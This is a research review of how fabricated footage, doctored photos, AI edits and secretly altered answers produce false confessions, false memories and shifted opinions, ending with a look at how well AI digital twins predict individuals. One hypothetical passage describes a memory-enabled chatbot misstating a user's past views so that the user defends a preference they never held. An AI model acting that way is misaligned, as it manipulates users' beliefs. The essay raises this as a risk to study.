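Nash and Wade studied how people respond to fabricated footage of themselves doing what they are accused of. They filmed 30 students at the University of Warwick taking a quiz and betting fake money on their answers. A green tick on the monitor meant students should take their winnings from the bank, a pile of money, and a red cross meant they should pay money back.

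The students came back two or three hours later for a second session. By then, the researchers had picked 10 to 20 seconds of film in which a student answered correctly and collected their winnings, and had changed the tick on the monitor to a cross, so the student seemed to be taking money they owed to the bank.

The experimenter accused every student of this and said that the film proved it. Half of the students also watched the clip. Students who signed a confession would lose their £6 fee, while those who refused would have to meet the professor in charge, who would decide whether to pay them. Those who signed then sat in a waiting room with someone posing as another participant, who asked what was going on. Two raters who did not know which students had watched the clip read transcripts of these conversations and judged whether each student believed the accusation.

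The researchers then repeated the experiment with 30 new students, 15 in each group. This time they made a less plausible accusation, that the students had wrongly taken money three times.

| Students who... | First experiment: saw video | First experiment: told only | Second experiment: saw video | Second experiment: told only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed when first asked | 15 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
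| Signed when first or second asked | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Fully believed they had done it | 10 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Thought they might have | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Speculated about or described how it happened | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Nearly everyone signed whether or not they saw the video, so the video could hardly have increased the number who signed. Kassin and colleagues write that all the participants confessed, but two students in the second experiment refused.

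The video affected what students believed. Across both experiments, 28 of the 30 who watched it thought they had or might have done what they were accused of, compared with 19 of the 30 who only heard about it. The effect differed between experiments. In the first, the video reduced the number of students who completely rejected the accusation, but hardly changed the number who were fully convinced. In the second, it greatly increased the number who were fully convinced (p = 0.003), but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers also counted students who were unsure. The groups, with 15 students each, were too small to show which pattern is typical.

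When the accusation was less plausible, the number of students who fully believed it fell from nine to two among those who only heard about the video, but stayed about the same among those who watched the video. Seeing the evidence may matter most when an accusation is hard to believe, though this compares students from two separate experiments.

Everyone heard the same accusation, so this design separates the effect of watching the evidence from the effect of being told about it. It can't show how much the students' own likeness mattered. Testing that would have required a third group shown equally damning evidence that didn't depict them, such as a printed log of their answers and payments.

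Nash and Wade also mentioned a video to every student they accused, so they accept that they can't say how many would have confessed anyway. However, many students who had only heard about the video said they wouldn't have believed the accusation without it.

Most of the students who believed they were guilty didn't seem to remember doing anything wrong. They had inferred their guilt from the video. When the supposed fellow participant asked one student whether they remembered it, the student said no, but that the video was quite clear.

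The clip was easy to accept because nearly all of it was true. The students really had taken money from the bank at that moment, in that room, wearing those clothes. The only false part was a mark on the monitor, which they might not have looked at carefully.

In *Delay and déjà vu* (2013), Wright, Wade and Watson falsely accused people of cheating in a driving test on spotting hazards, and showed some of them a fake video or photograph of the cheating. The false evidence had a stronger effect when people saw it after a nine-minute delay or more than once. An accuser who can replay a clip over several days would have both advantages.

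### When people know they didn't do it

Cole, Teboul and colleagues (2013), in *False Confessions and the Use of Incriminating Evidence*, argue that the typing experiment demonstrates the effect of uncertainty more than the effect of false evidence. They tested an accusation that people could be sure was false. Fifty-five people each filled in a questionnaire alone in a room where a broken lamp was already lying on the table. The researcher then came in, acted surprised and asked whether they had knocked it over. In 26 cases, an administrative assistant sitting outside claimed to have heard the lamp break while the participant was in the room.

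Nobody confessed or even said they might have done it. This fits the idea that people resist an accusation when they are confident they would remember the act. The participants had seen that the lamp was already broken when they sat down, and a witness's claim couldn't easily make them doubt that.

But the experiment put little pressure on them. The researcher asked a few questions and stopped, without threatening to withhold their $10 or asking them to sign anything. The assistant's evidence was also weak, since she claimed only to have heard something break. With just 26 people in that group, the true rate of confession could be as high as about one in ten. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that longer questioning and other techniques might have drawn at least one false confession.

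Three of the five authors were senior partners at Wicklander-Zulawski, a firm that trains interrogators. Later, in 2017, the firm stopped teaching the Reid technique, the confrontational method that has most influenced American police, citing the risk of false confessions. The firm's president is among the practitioners whom Kassin and colleagues quote or cite as opponents of using false evidence.

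People who are sure they are innocent can still make a compliant confession. Perillo and Kassin showed this with bluffs, in which an interrogator claims that evidence exists but doesn't say that it proves guilt. In one experiment, they used the crashing computer again and told some students that a server had recorded every keystroke, but that nobody could check the record until the professor arrived with the password. Of the students who heard this bluff, 87% signed a confession, compared with 27% of those who heard neither a bluff nor a false witness, even though an innocent student should find the bluff reassuring.

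PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* also describes their experiment on cheating, which addresses the objection that a stray keystroke is too trivial and too easy to be unsure about. The experimenter accused students of sharing answers, in breach of their university's honour code. She told some of them that a hidden camera had filmed the session, but that a technician couldn't retrieve the film for several hours. Half of the innocent students who heard this bluff confessed, compared with none of those who didn't hear it.

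Most of the innocent students who confessed after hearing about the camera said it had influenced their decision. They expected the film to clear them, so signing seemed like a harmless way to end an unpleasant conversation. Many who refused to sign also cited the camera as a reason to hold out. In another experiment with the crashing computer, nobody who signed came to believe they had pressed the key.

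An accuser who only wants a signed confession may not need a fabricated video, because saying that a real one exists can be enough. This bluff exploits people's confidence in their own memory, whereas the doctored clip in the Warwick study makes them doubt it.

These experiments also can't reproduce the stakes of a criminal case, since participants risk losing £6 or course credit rather than going to prison. Reid's *Research Review*, from a company that sells interrogation training, objects that laboratory findings are hard to apply to real interrogations. That's a fair concern, but the differences don't all make real suspects less likely to confess. Suspects have far more to lose by confessing, but police can also question them for far longer than a university would permit.

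### Accusing somebody else

A doctored video can also make people sign false statements about others. In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010), 60 people did the gambling task beside someone secretly working for the researchers. The researchers then falsely told them that this person had cheated, asked them to sign a statement that they had seen it happen, and warned that the statement could be used in disciplinary action.

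One group was told only that the researchers suspected cheating, another was told that a camera had caught it, and the third saw a doctored video of it. According to the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of the people who saw the video signed when first asked, and another 10% signed the second time. About 10% of those who were only told about the video signed, as did about 5% of those who heard nothing about one. The paper's abstract reports a smaller gap, in which people who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as the others.

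The university describes this as people believing the video over what they had seen themselves. But they were busy with their own questions and may not have watched their neighbour closely. The signatures also don't show what they believed. Some may have reasoned that the cheating must have happened beside them and signed to be helpful.

This experiment was about another person's conduct, so the video was not a self-simulation. But it shows that a doctored video can sway people even when it doesn't show them doing anything wrong. At least part of the effect of fabricated self-evidence therefore probably comes from people's general trust in video rather than from seeing their own likeness.

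### Real interrogations

False evidence can have far more serious consequences than a lost fee, as it did for two innocent teenagers whose cases Kassin and colleagues describe. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dying. Police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. He began to doubt himself, then said "it really looks like I did it", and hours later described cutting her throat. Police also used false evidence when they questioned 14-year-old Michael Crowe about his sister's murder, and he concluded that he had killed her but could not say how.

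Marty Tankleff, aged 17, confessed after a detective told him that his father had woken from a coma and named him as the attacker. In fact, his father never regained consciousness. Police told Gary Gauger that they had found bloody clothes in his bedroom, and he concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout. A blackout would explain why he didn't remember killing them, so he could no longer treat his lack of memory as evidence that he was innocent.

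American police may lawfully lie about evidence, and a spoken lie was enough to persuade these suspects without a convincing forgery. A video might have persuaded them sooner, but their cases can't show how much it would have added. The cases also can't isolate the effect of the lie, because the suspects faced other pressures at the same time.

A 2023 meta-analysis found that the odds of a false confession were 2.88 times as high when interrogators presented false evidence as when they questioned people directly. If 20% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 42% would confess when shown false evidence. The estimate comes from experiments, so it doesn't measure how often real suspects confess falsely.

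People under 21 make up a disproportionate share of proven false confessors. In a version of the typing experiment, adolescents aged 12 to 16 were more likely to sign than people aged 18 to 26, especially when they faced false evidence. Bailenson's whale experiment suggested that children also have more trouble than adults telling simulation from reality, so showing a child a fabricated video of themselves may be particularly dangerous.

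In another typing experiment, people whom researchers had kept awake all night were more likely to sign a confession the next morning than those who had slept. Most interrogations in the United States and Britain last between half an hour and two hours, but the interrogation averaged 16.3 hours in proven false confessions where its length was recorded. That is long enough to deprive a suspect of a night's sleep.

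Psychologists call it memory distrust syndrome when suspects come to doubt their own memories and accept what the police suggest. In Iceland in the 1970s, five suspects developed a deep distrust of their memories after long interrogations in solitary confinement, and their false beliefs lasted from a month to several years. Mental illness can make people more vulnerable to this syndrome. A general tendency to accept other people's suggestions is also linked to false confessions, though the link is much weaker in experiments than in studies of real suspects.

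### From a doctored clip to AI video

Nash and Wade needed real film of the same person doing almost the same thing a few hours earlier. With AI, an accuser can start from a photograph and a short voice recording and show someone in places they have never been. That allows for many more false accusations, but may also make them less believable. A student who sees a wholly invented clip of herself emptying a shop till would not remember standing at the till, and may notice that she has never owned the coat she wears in the clip. She is in much the same position as the people with the broken lamp.

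The Warwick results therefore probably apply best to small changes in genuine recordings. An accuser could use AI to change one sentence in a recorded phone call or the label on a package that someone really carried. The risk is also greater when people remember little that they could check the evidence against, for example because they were drunk or exhausted, or the event was a routine shift months ago. Someone who is rested and clearly remembers the day should be much harder to convince.

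Public awareness of deepfakes may not give much protection, because people who know that videos can be faked can still fail to suspect a particular one, especially when it comes from a university researcher. Before their experiments, Nash and Wade asked 66 volunteers about photo and video editing. Three-quarters could name at least one program, and half had edited digital media themselves. Yet four students in the second experiment became suspicious and had to be replaced, and neither of the two who had seen the video suggested that anyone had tampered with it.

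People hear far more about fake videos now than they did in 2008, so they may become suspicious sooner. Nash and Wade suggested testing whether reminders about digital manipulation would lead people to trust their own knowledge over what they see, and such tests would be particularly useful now.

Recent research on warnings is discouraging, but it concerns judgments of other people. In Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, viewers watched a deepfake of someone seeming to confess to a crime or a moral wrong. Some first read a warning that it was fake. Across three experiments with a total of 673 people, many still relied on the video to judge the person's guilt. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair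 the damage to the politicians' reputations, although most of the ill feeling faded within a week.

Viewers in these studies had no memories of their own to compare with the video. A warning might help an accused person more, because they do have such memories and the warning would give them a reason to trust them. But an accuser who wants a confession won't give a warning.

Knowing about deepfakes offers less protection against compliant confessions. A worker may be certain that a video of her stealing is fake and still sign a confession because she expects her manager to believe it. If managers also know about deepfakes, she has more reason to hope that someone will check the recording, but that helps only if she thinks of it under pressure and trusts someone to look.

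Even suspects who wonder whether the evidence is fabricated may be talked out of their doubts. Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant in Israel whom police suspected of murdering a girl, answered "Impossible" when detectives falsely told him that her blood was on his toolbox and clothes. That night he asked his cellmate whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, assured him that they wouldn't. Zadorov later confessed and was convicted, though the conviction has since been overturned.

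## Can a false picture or record of yourself change what you remember or think?

Most of the students who believed the doctored gambling clip inferred that they must have cheated but did not remember doing it. Memory researchers measure belief that an event happened separately from memory of it. False pictures can produce both false beliefs and false memories, even when nobody accuses the viewer of anything.

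### How people tell memories from imagination

Someone who pictures themselves on a beach may be remembering a holiday, a photograph, a dream or a relative's story, and has to judge which it is. Psychologists call this judgement source monitoring. In *Time to rewrite your autobiography?*, Wade and Laney (2008) explain that people usually judge correctly because real memories tend to be more coherent than imagined events and to contain more sights, sounds and smells. People mistake an imagined event for a real one when it has the same qualities.

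In *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, Nash, Wade and Brewer consider three ways a doctored picture could create a false memory. It could make an event feel familiar, and people could mistake that familiarity for remembering. It could supply vivid details, such as what the room looked like, that make the event easier to imagine. Or it could seem so credible that people lower their standards and accept a faint mental image as a memory.

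### The balloon ride

In a well-known experiment that Wade and Laney describe, adults looked at four photographs of themselves as children. Three were real, and the researchers had edited the fourth to show the participant on a hot-air balloon ride that relatives confirmed had never happened. Participants tried to remember all four events in three sessions within two weeks. By the end, half of them remembered something about the balloon ride. One was "pretty certain" that their mother had stayed on the ground to take the photo.

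A real photograph can also help create a false memory. In another experiment, adults heard a made-up story about getting into trouble at school for hiding slime in their teacher's desk. Of those who heard only the story, 23% came to remember the prank, compared with 65% of those who also received their real class photo from that year. The photo didn't show the prank, but it may have reminded people what their teacher and classmates looked like, which would have made the scene easier to picture.

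Participants could be inventing memories to please the researchers. To test this, one team misled people about the purpose of a study that planted false memories of loving asparagus the first time they tried it. Only 8% worked out the real purpose, but 40% of those given the false suggestion still developed the memory, about the same share as in similar studies.

Talking to someone who would have been there may offer some protection against false memories. When pairs of adult siblings tried to recall a balloon ride that never happened, almost a quarter of participants reported false memories, but the rate fell sharply after the siblings discussed it with each other. Wade and Laney suggest that sceptical siblings pressed the others to think about where their memories had come from.

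### Seeing yourself in the clip

Nobody in the balloon experiment saw a picture of another child in a balloon, so we can't tell how much it mattered that people saw themselves. Nash and colleagues made a similar comparison with video. They filmed 60 people, mostly students, at the University of Warwick as they sat opposite a research assistant and copied 26 simple actions. Two days later, the participants watched 12 short clips. Two of these showed actions, such as saluting or clapping, that they had neither seen nor performed in the first session.

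A third of the participants saw themselves on one side of the screen, apparently watching the assistant do the new action. Another third saw the same footage of the assistant with their own half of the screen covered. The rest saw a stranger do all the actions in a different room. Everyone then rated how sure they were that they had done various actions and how clearly they remembered doing them.

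All three kinds of clip made people more certain that they had performed the new actions, compared with similar actions that appeared in no clip. This supports the familiarity explanation. But the clips that included the participants had a much larger effect than the other two kinds, with d above 1.24 for both belief and memory. The clips of the assistant alone showed the right person in the right room but worked no better than those of the stranger, so vivid detail doesn't seem to have added much.

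With only 20 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, this is some of the best evidence that seeing oneself matters, because everyone saw the same kinds of action. The doctored clips showed participants watching the action, not performing it. Since participants had copied everything else they watched, they could infer that they had copied this action too. Their own image probably worked mainly as proof that the clip came from the first session. A look-alike on a treadmill may work differently, motivating people because they identify with it.

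The actions were also trivial, and people took the memory test within minutes of watching. When the researchers later asked which two actions in the video had never happened, 60% of participants named both correctly. People would almost never do that by guessing, so many still had enough real memory to identify the fake actions once they knew there were some.

False memories of small actions can last longer than a few minutes. In *Digitally manipulating memory*, Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009) had people copy simple actions, watch doctored videos suggesting that they had performed others, and imagine performing some of these. Two weeks later, the videos alone and imagination alone had each often distorted people's beliefs and memories. Combining them had at least as much effect as the sum of their separate effects. An interactive simulation could easily combine them by showing someone a false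 scene and then asking them to imagine how it felt.

### Children who watched themselves

The experiment by Segovia and Bailenson (2009) is weaker evidence about the effect of likeness than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned 55 preschool and elementary-school children to watch a look-alike of themselves swim with whales, watch another child do so, imagine the event, or sit idle. They questioned the children before this, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

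Preschool children were about equally likely to develop false memories in all four groups, including the one that sat idle. Elementary-school children developed more false memories after watching themselves than after sitting idle, but imagining the event also had this effect. The statistically corrected p-value for the difference between watching themselves and sitting idle was 0.03 in the immediate interview and 0.06 five days later.

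Hancock and Bailenson cite this experiment as evidence that watching one's own double causes false memories "compared with watching scenes of another person", but the published abstract reports that children who watched their double differed significantly only from the idle group. The 55 children were split across two age bands and four conditions, so each combination had about seven children, too few to tell whether the child's own face mattered.

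### AI-edited pictures

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI edits distort memory. The researchers gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 pictures, including holiday views, a wedding and politicians shaking hands. After two minutes of Pac-Man, participants saw a second set, which the researchers labelled as AI-enhanced. In two of the four groups, AI had changed something in half of the pictures, for example by removing a bride's smile or adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the originals. The table shows how many answers people got wrong on average about the 12 pictures that AI edited for those two groups, and how confident they were in their wrong answers.

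| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Confidence in them (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Editing the pictures clearly increased the number of errors. The evidence that video makes memory even worse is more mixed. People who saw videos of the edited pictures gave fewer correct answers than those who saw the edited stills, and were more confident in their wrong ones. But the researchers do not report a significant difference in the number of false memories.

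Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that the false memories formed despite the label, but every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Participants also had only about five seconds to view each original, and some may simply have mixed up two similar pictures seen minutes apart. The researchers didn't test whether the errors lasted.

None of the pictures showed the participants. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) used people's own photographs, but interviewed the participants instead of testing their memory. Twelve people used AI to edit pictures they had taken up to ten years earlier, and eight worried that convincing edits could change what they remembered. One woman, who had swapped hats with a friend in a holiday photo, replaced the friend's hat with her own. She feared that if she kept the edited version,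 she would eventually forget the swap.

Another woman asked the AI to tidy up some birthday balloons. The result misspelled "birthday", but she said it matched her memory better than the original, because the balloons had still been neat when she first saw them. She also said she felt her memory had been altered. She may have been right about the balloons, or the edit may have changed how she remembered them, and we can't tell which from an interview.

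Participants objected most to edited faces, which they rated the least realistic of the elements they changed. One said it was like "looking at another person". They readily accepted changes to the weather or background. If this holds for more people, a false picture of someone may be most convincing when it changes their surroundings but not their face, as the doctored gambling clip did.

### Are pictures worse than words?

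A convincing deepfake isn't always more misleading than a written description. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes, including invented ones such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Participants read a short description of each remake and sometimes also saw a clip, which was a deepfake if the remake was invented. On average, 49% claimed to remember an invented remake. Adding a deepfake didn't significantly change the rate for any of the four invented remakes. For *The Matrix*, 39% claimed to remember the remake after seeing a clip and 45% after only reading about it.

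The 49% includes people who said they had only heard of the remake, so it is a generous count. But the researchers counted answers the same way with and without a clip, so this doesn't undermine the comparison.

Murphy and colleagues describe a study of the balloon ride in which 80% of people developed a false memory after reading about the ride, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photo of themselves. They suggest that a description leaves people more to imagine than a photo does, and that people later mistake the imagined details for memories.

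This doesn't contradict the Warwick results, because the experiment with copied actions had no group that only read about the actions. A picture may help most when people have a reason to doubt the claim, as with the less plausible accusation in the gambling experiments. Claims about a film remake or a childhood outing are easy to believe without proof.

Sometimes people accept a claim about their past just because it seems to come from a computer. In studies that Wade and Laney describe, participants filled in questionnaires about food and were told that a sophisticated program would analyse their answers. They then received a "profile", identical for everyone in their group, with claims such as that hard-boiled eggs had made them ill as children. About half developed a false memory or belief, and many then said they liked eggs less. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*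 describes a similar study in which researchers falsely told 180 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. A significant minority came to believe it after first denying it, and the researchers followed their behaviour for up to four months.

### Defending answers you never gave

False records can also change people's opinions. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly alter a choice someone has just made and then ask them to explain it. In the original experiment, people looked at two photographs and chose the face they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other one. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

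In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) gave some voters a false record of their own survey answers during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol tax. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet favouring the other side and stuck it over their answers. The other 47 kept their own answers.

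People corrected only 22% of the altered answers that the experimenter asked them to explain, and they blamed their own carelessness in reading or filling in the sheet. Just one person suspected a trick. The experimenter then added up the answers on the sheet, and 92% of people accepted a total that conflicted with their original position.

They then marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line between the two coalitions. On average, they moved 15.9 millimetres toward the altered answers, while the comparison group moved 1.7 millimetres toward their real ones. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% became undecided. The paper's headline figure of 48% open to changing sides also counts people who were undecided from the start.

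The shift in voting intention may partly reflect a wish to seem consistent, since someone who has just defended a set of answers to an experimenter may feel awkward about contradicting them a minute later. The researchers didn't check whether the shift lasted.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Shortly before the 2015 presidential run-off, they tried a similar trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires. Participants noticed something wrong with 40% of the altered answers they had to explain, and nobody who had favoured either candidate changed their mind. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions missed what they cared about.

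The researchers also ran an online version, which 3,106 people finished. Participants failed to notice 55% of the altered answers. But even when they didn't notice, they were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, as if something felt wrong.

People can apparently accept a changed answer about one policy without changing their political loyalties. Argentina's election was also highly polarised, which may have made its voters harder to influence than Sweden's. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily", which is a smaller change than deciding to vote for one.

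### How long the change lasts

The best evidence for lasting change is about specific policies. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people in Sweden rate political statements on a tablet. The tablet secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm the displayed answers, while the rest also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers.

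When participants rated the same statements again on paper, their views had shifted towards the altered answers, and some of the shift remained about a week later. The shift was much larger among those who had explained the answers. Since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, giving reasons probably caused the extra change. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

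This fits Bem's self-perception theory, since these people had heard themselves argue for the altered answers. But the effect may not last for every kind of choice. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which false feedback about choices between faces changed people's preferences at first but not a week later. This may be because people have little to argue about when they prefer one stranger's face to another.

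Altered answers can also distort memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered versions of their answers later gave a different answer in a memory questionnaire 70% of the time, nearly always in the altered direction. They changed only 19% of the answers that the researchers had left alone. Part of this gap may arise because people more readily accepted changes to answers they were unsure about, which were the most likely to change anyway.

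### An AI that tells you what you believe

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could have a similar effect by misreporting a user's views. Suppose someone complains to it about a noisy flatmate. Months later, it tells them that they have always preferred living alone, and asks why. They don't remember exactly what they said, so they accept the summary and think of reasons. If the Swedish results carry over, giving those reasons could strengthen a preference they never expressed. The error in the summary could be accidental. A self-clone could make the same false claim in the first person.

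Applying these findings to AI simulations is an inference, because none of the experiments used a chatbot. The closest test is the online experiment by Rieznik and colleagues. At the end, the experiment's website told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they opposed. The researchers included terms such as "machine learning" to make the claim sound scientific. Afterwards, 5% of these participants changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

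That result makes it unlikely that a single automated verdict would change many people's votes in a polarised election. It is weaker evidence about preferences people hold less firmly, such as where to live or what to study. The website also did not ask people to defend its verdict, and in Sweden, defending an altered answer made the change larger. But the Swedish participants had just marked their answers themselves and had little reason to doubt the sheet. Chatbot users know that AI makes mistakes, and they can often look up the old conversation.

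Researchers could test this directly by giving some users accurate summaries of their views and others slightly altered ones. They would ask half of each group to explain the summary they received, then check everyone's opinions a month later.

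## How well can AI predict what a particular person would think or become?

You can check a chatbot's summary of an old conversation, but not its forecast of how you would feel about a job you have never done. The forecast may still deserve some weight. If an old friend who often guesses your reactions correctly says you would hate living in the country, that's a reason to hesitate before buying a farmhouse. A simulation of you with a similar record would deserve similar weight, but not one that only looks like you and makes up your reaction.

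### Testing a simulated person

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as a particular real person. A self-clone is a digital twin that talks to the person it copies. Researchers test a twin by asking it and the person the same questions and comparing their answers.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to predict how that person would answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

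The twins gave the same answer as the person they simulated 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers. Dividing 69% by 81% to account for this inconsistency gives the paper's headline score of 0.85.

The adjustment is reasonable, since a twin can hardly predict an answer that the person changes from one week to the next. However, random guessing would still score 0.33 after the adjustment, because it would be right 27% of the time. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

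For a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave the twins survey answers as well as the interview. These twins matched the person 73% of the time, compared with 61% for twins that had only demographic information. The twins did worse at predicting behaviour. In five economic games played for money, none of the prompt-based twins predicted people's choices better than guessing the group's average.

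### Harder tests

The largest test so far used digital twins, which are AI simulations of particular people, from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. On questions held back from the twins, their accuracy reached 87% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job.

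| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (ordinary language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer came to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. Correlation measures whether people whose twins gave high answers tended to give high answers themselves. Building the twins from hundreds of personal answers improved the correlation but barely changed accuracy, and a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

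A twin can look accurate even if it captures little about any individual. In an invented example, four people rate how much they would like to live abroad, from 1 to 7.

| | Real answer | Twin's answer | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average error | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The twins get the group's average exactly right. Their average error is 1.5 points on a scale that spans six points, so their accuracy is 0.75, about the same as in the real study. But they give the same answer for Ana, who would hate living abroad, and Dev, who would love it. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones is zero, and answering 4 for everybody would have been just as accurate. A company could use these twins to plan flights for all four people, but Ana's twin is not a reliable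 source of advice for her.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found much the same in real data. They used the Twin-2K-500 twins to re-create 12 experiments, including one on framing, which tested whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The framing effect was similar in twins (d = 0.94) and people (d = 0.76). Among people who saw the same wording, however, the correlation between people and their twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. In a more favourable test, about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, the best of six models averaged 0.22.

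When the twins answered wrongly, their answers often shifted towards the language model's defaults. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They also showed more trust in other people, and more comfort with algorithms making hiring decisions, than those people's answers did. A self-clone might therefore tell its user "we don't mind a computer screening our application" when the user does mind. Part of the cause may be post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes benchmark results in which post-training made models behave less like people.

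The later results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging, since their best twins matched the person's answers more often than the generic model's. The questions may explain part of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about backgrounds and settled attitudes, and people state or imply many of their answers during a two-hour interview. Peng and colleagues presented people with new situations. If this explanation is right, a self-clone should be fairly good at repeating its user's known views but much worse at predicting how they would react to something unfamiliar, which is when they would most want a forecast.

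### Forecasting a life

Predicting what will happen to someone is a different task from predicting their answers, and researchers have worked on it for longer. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, using nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each child's life up to age nine. Researchers scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent lost their job. At 0.19, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average grade for every child.

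*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study to check whether the organisers had picked six unusually difficult ones. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Height and parents' marital status were much more predictable. A model with a single variable usually did almost as well as the complex ones.

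To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He went to school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A survey at age nine could not have recorded this later move. His mother ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

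Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error, which arises because people who look identical in the data go on to lead different lives. Learning error arises when a model misjudges the average outcome for people with a given history. A better algorithm can reduce only learning error. The Challenge looked six years ahead, while an AI future self often claims to speak from thirty years ahead, which leaves far more time for events that the data can't predict.

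Government registers cover many more people than surveys do. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that treats Danish register data as a sequence of events and predicts whether a person aged 30 to 55 will die within four years. But more data doesn't always help. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model trained on the population register identified 64% of those who did, and only 55% of the people it picked had a child. A language model fine-tuned on life histories did slightly worse than established methods.

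The contest also had a smaller survey, which asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A simple model that used only these answers did at least as well as 62% of the entries. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conceiving and carrying a pregnancy, and their figures imply that it accounts for at most half of the births the best survey model missed. Better models may be able to predict some of the rest.

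A result more favourable to AI comes from *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025), which analysed essays that British 11-year-olds wrote in 1969 on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Features that software extracted from the essays predicted how much education the children would have by age 33, with an R² of 0.26. Adding teachers' ratings and genetic data raised the R² to 0.38. The same essays predicted reading ability much better (0.59), so they probably predicted education by showing how well a child wrote, whether or not the imagined life came true.

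In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. It correctly predicted the type of the next major event in a person's life 62% of the time, compared with 58% for the best standard method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35% of the time, compared with 15%, which is a real improvement in predicting when events happen. It was less accurate for people in their twenties, who are the main audience for the simulated future selves that researchers have tested.

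### Plausible futures and probable ones

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The systems that generate AI future selves aren't designed to be calibrated. The life-paths system, for example, generated a happy life for each option and didn't estimate how likely either was.

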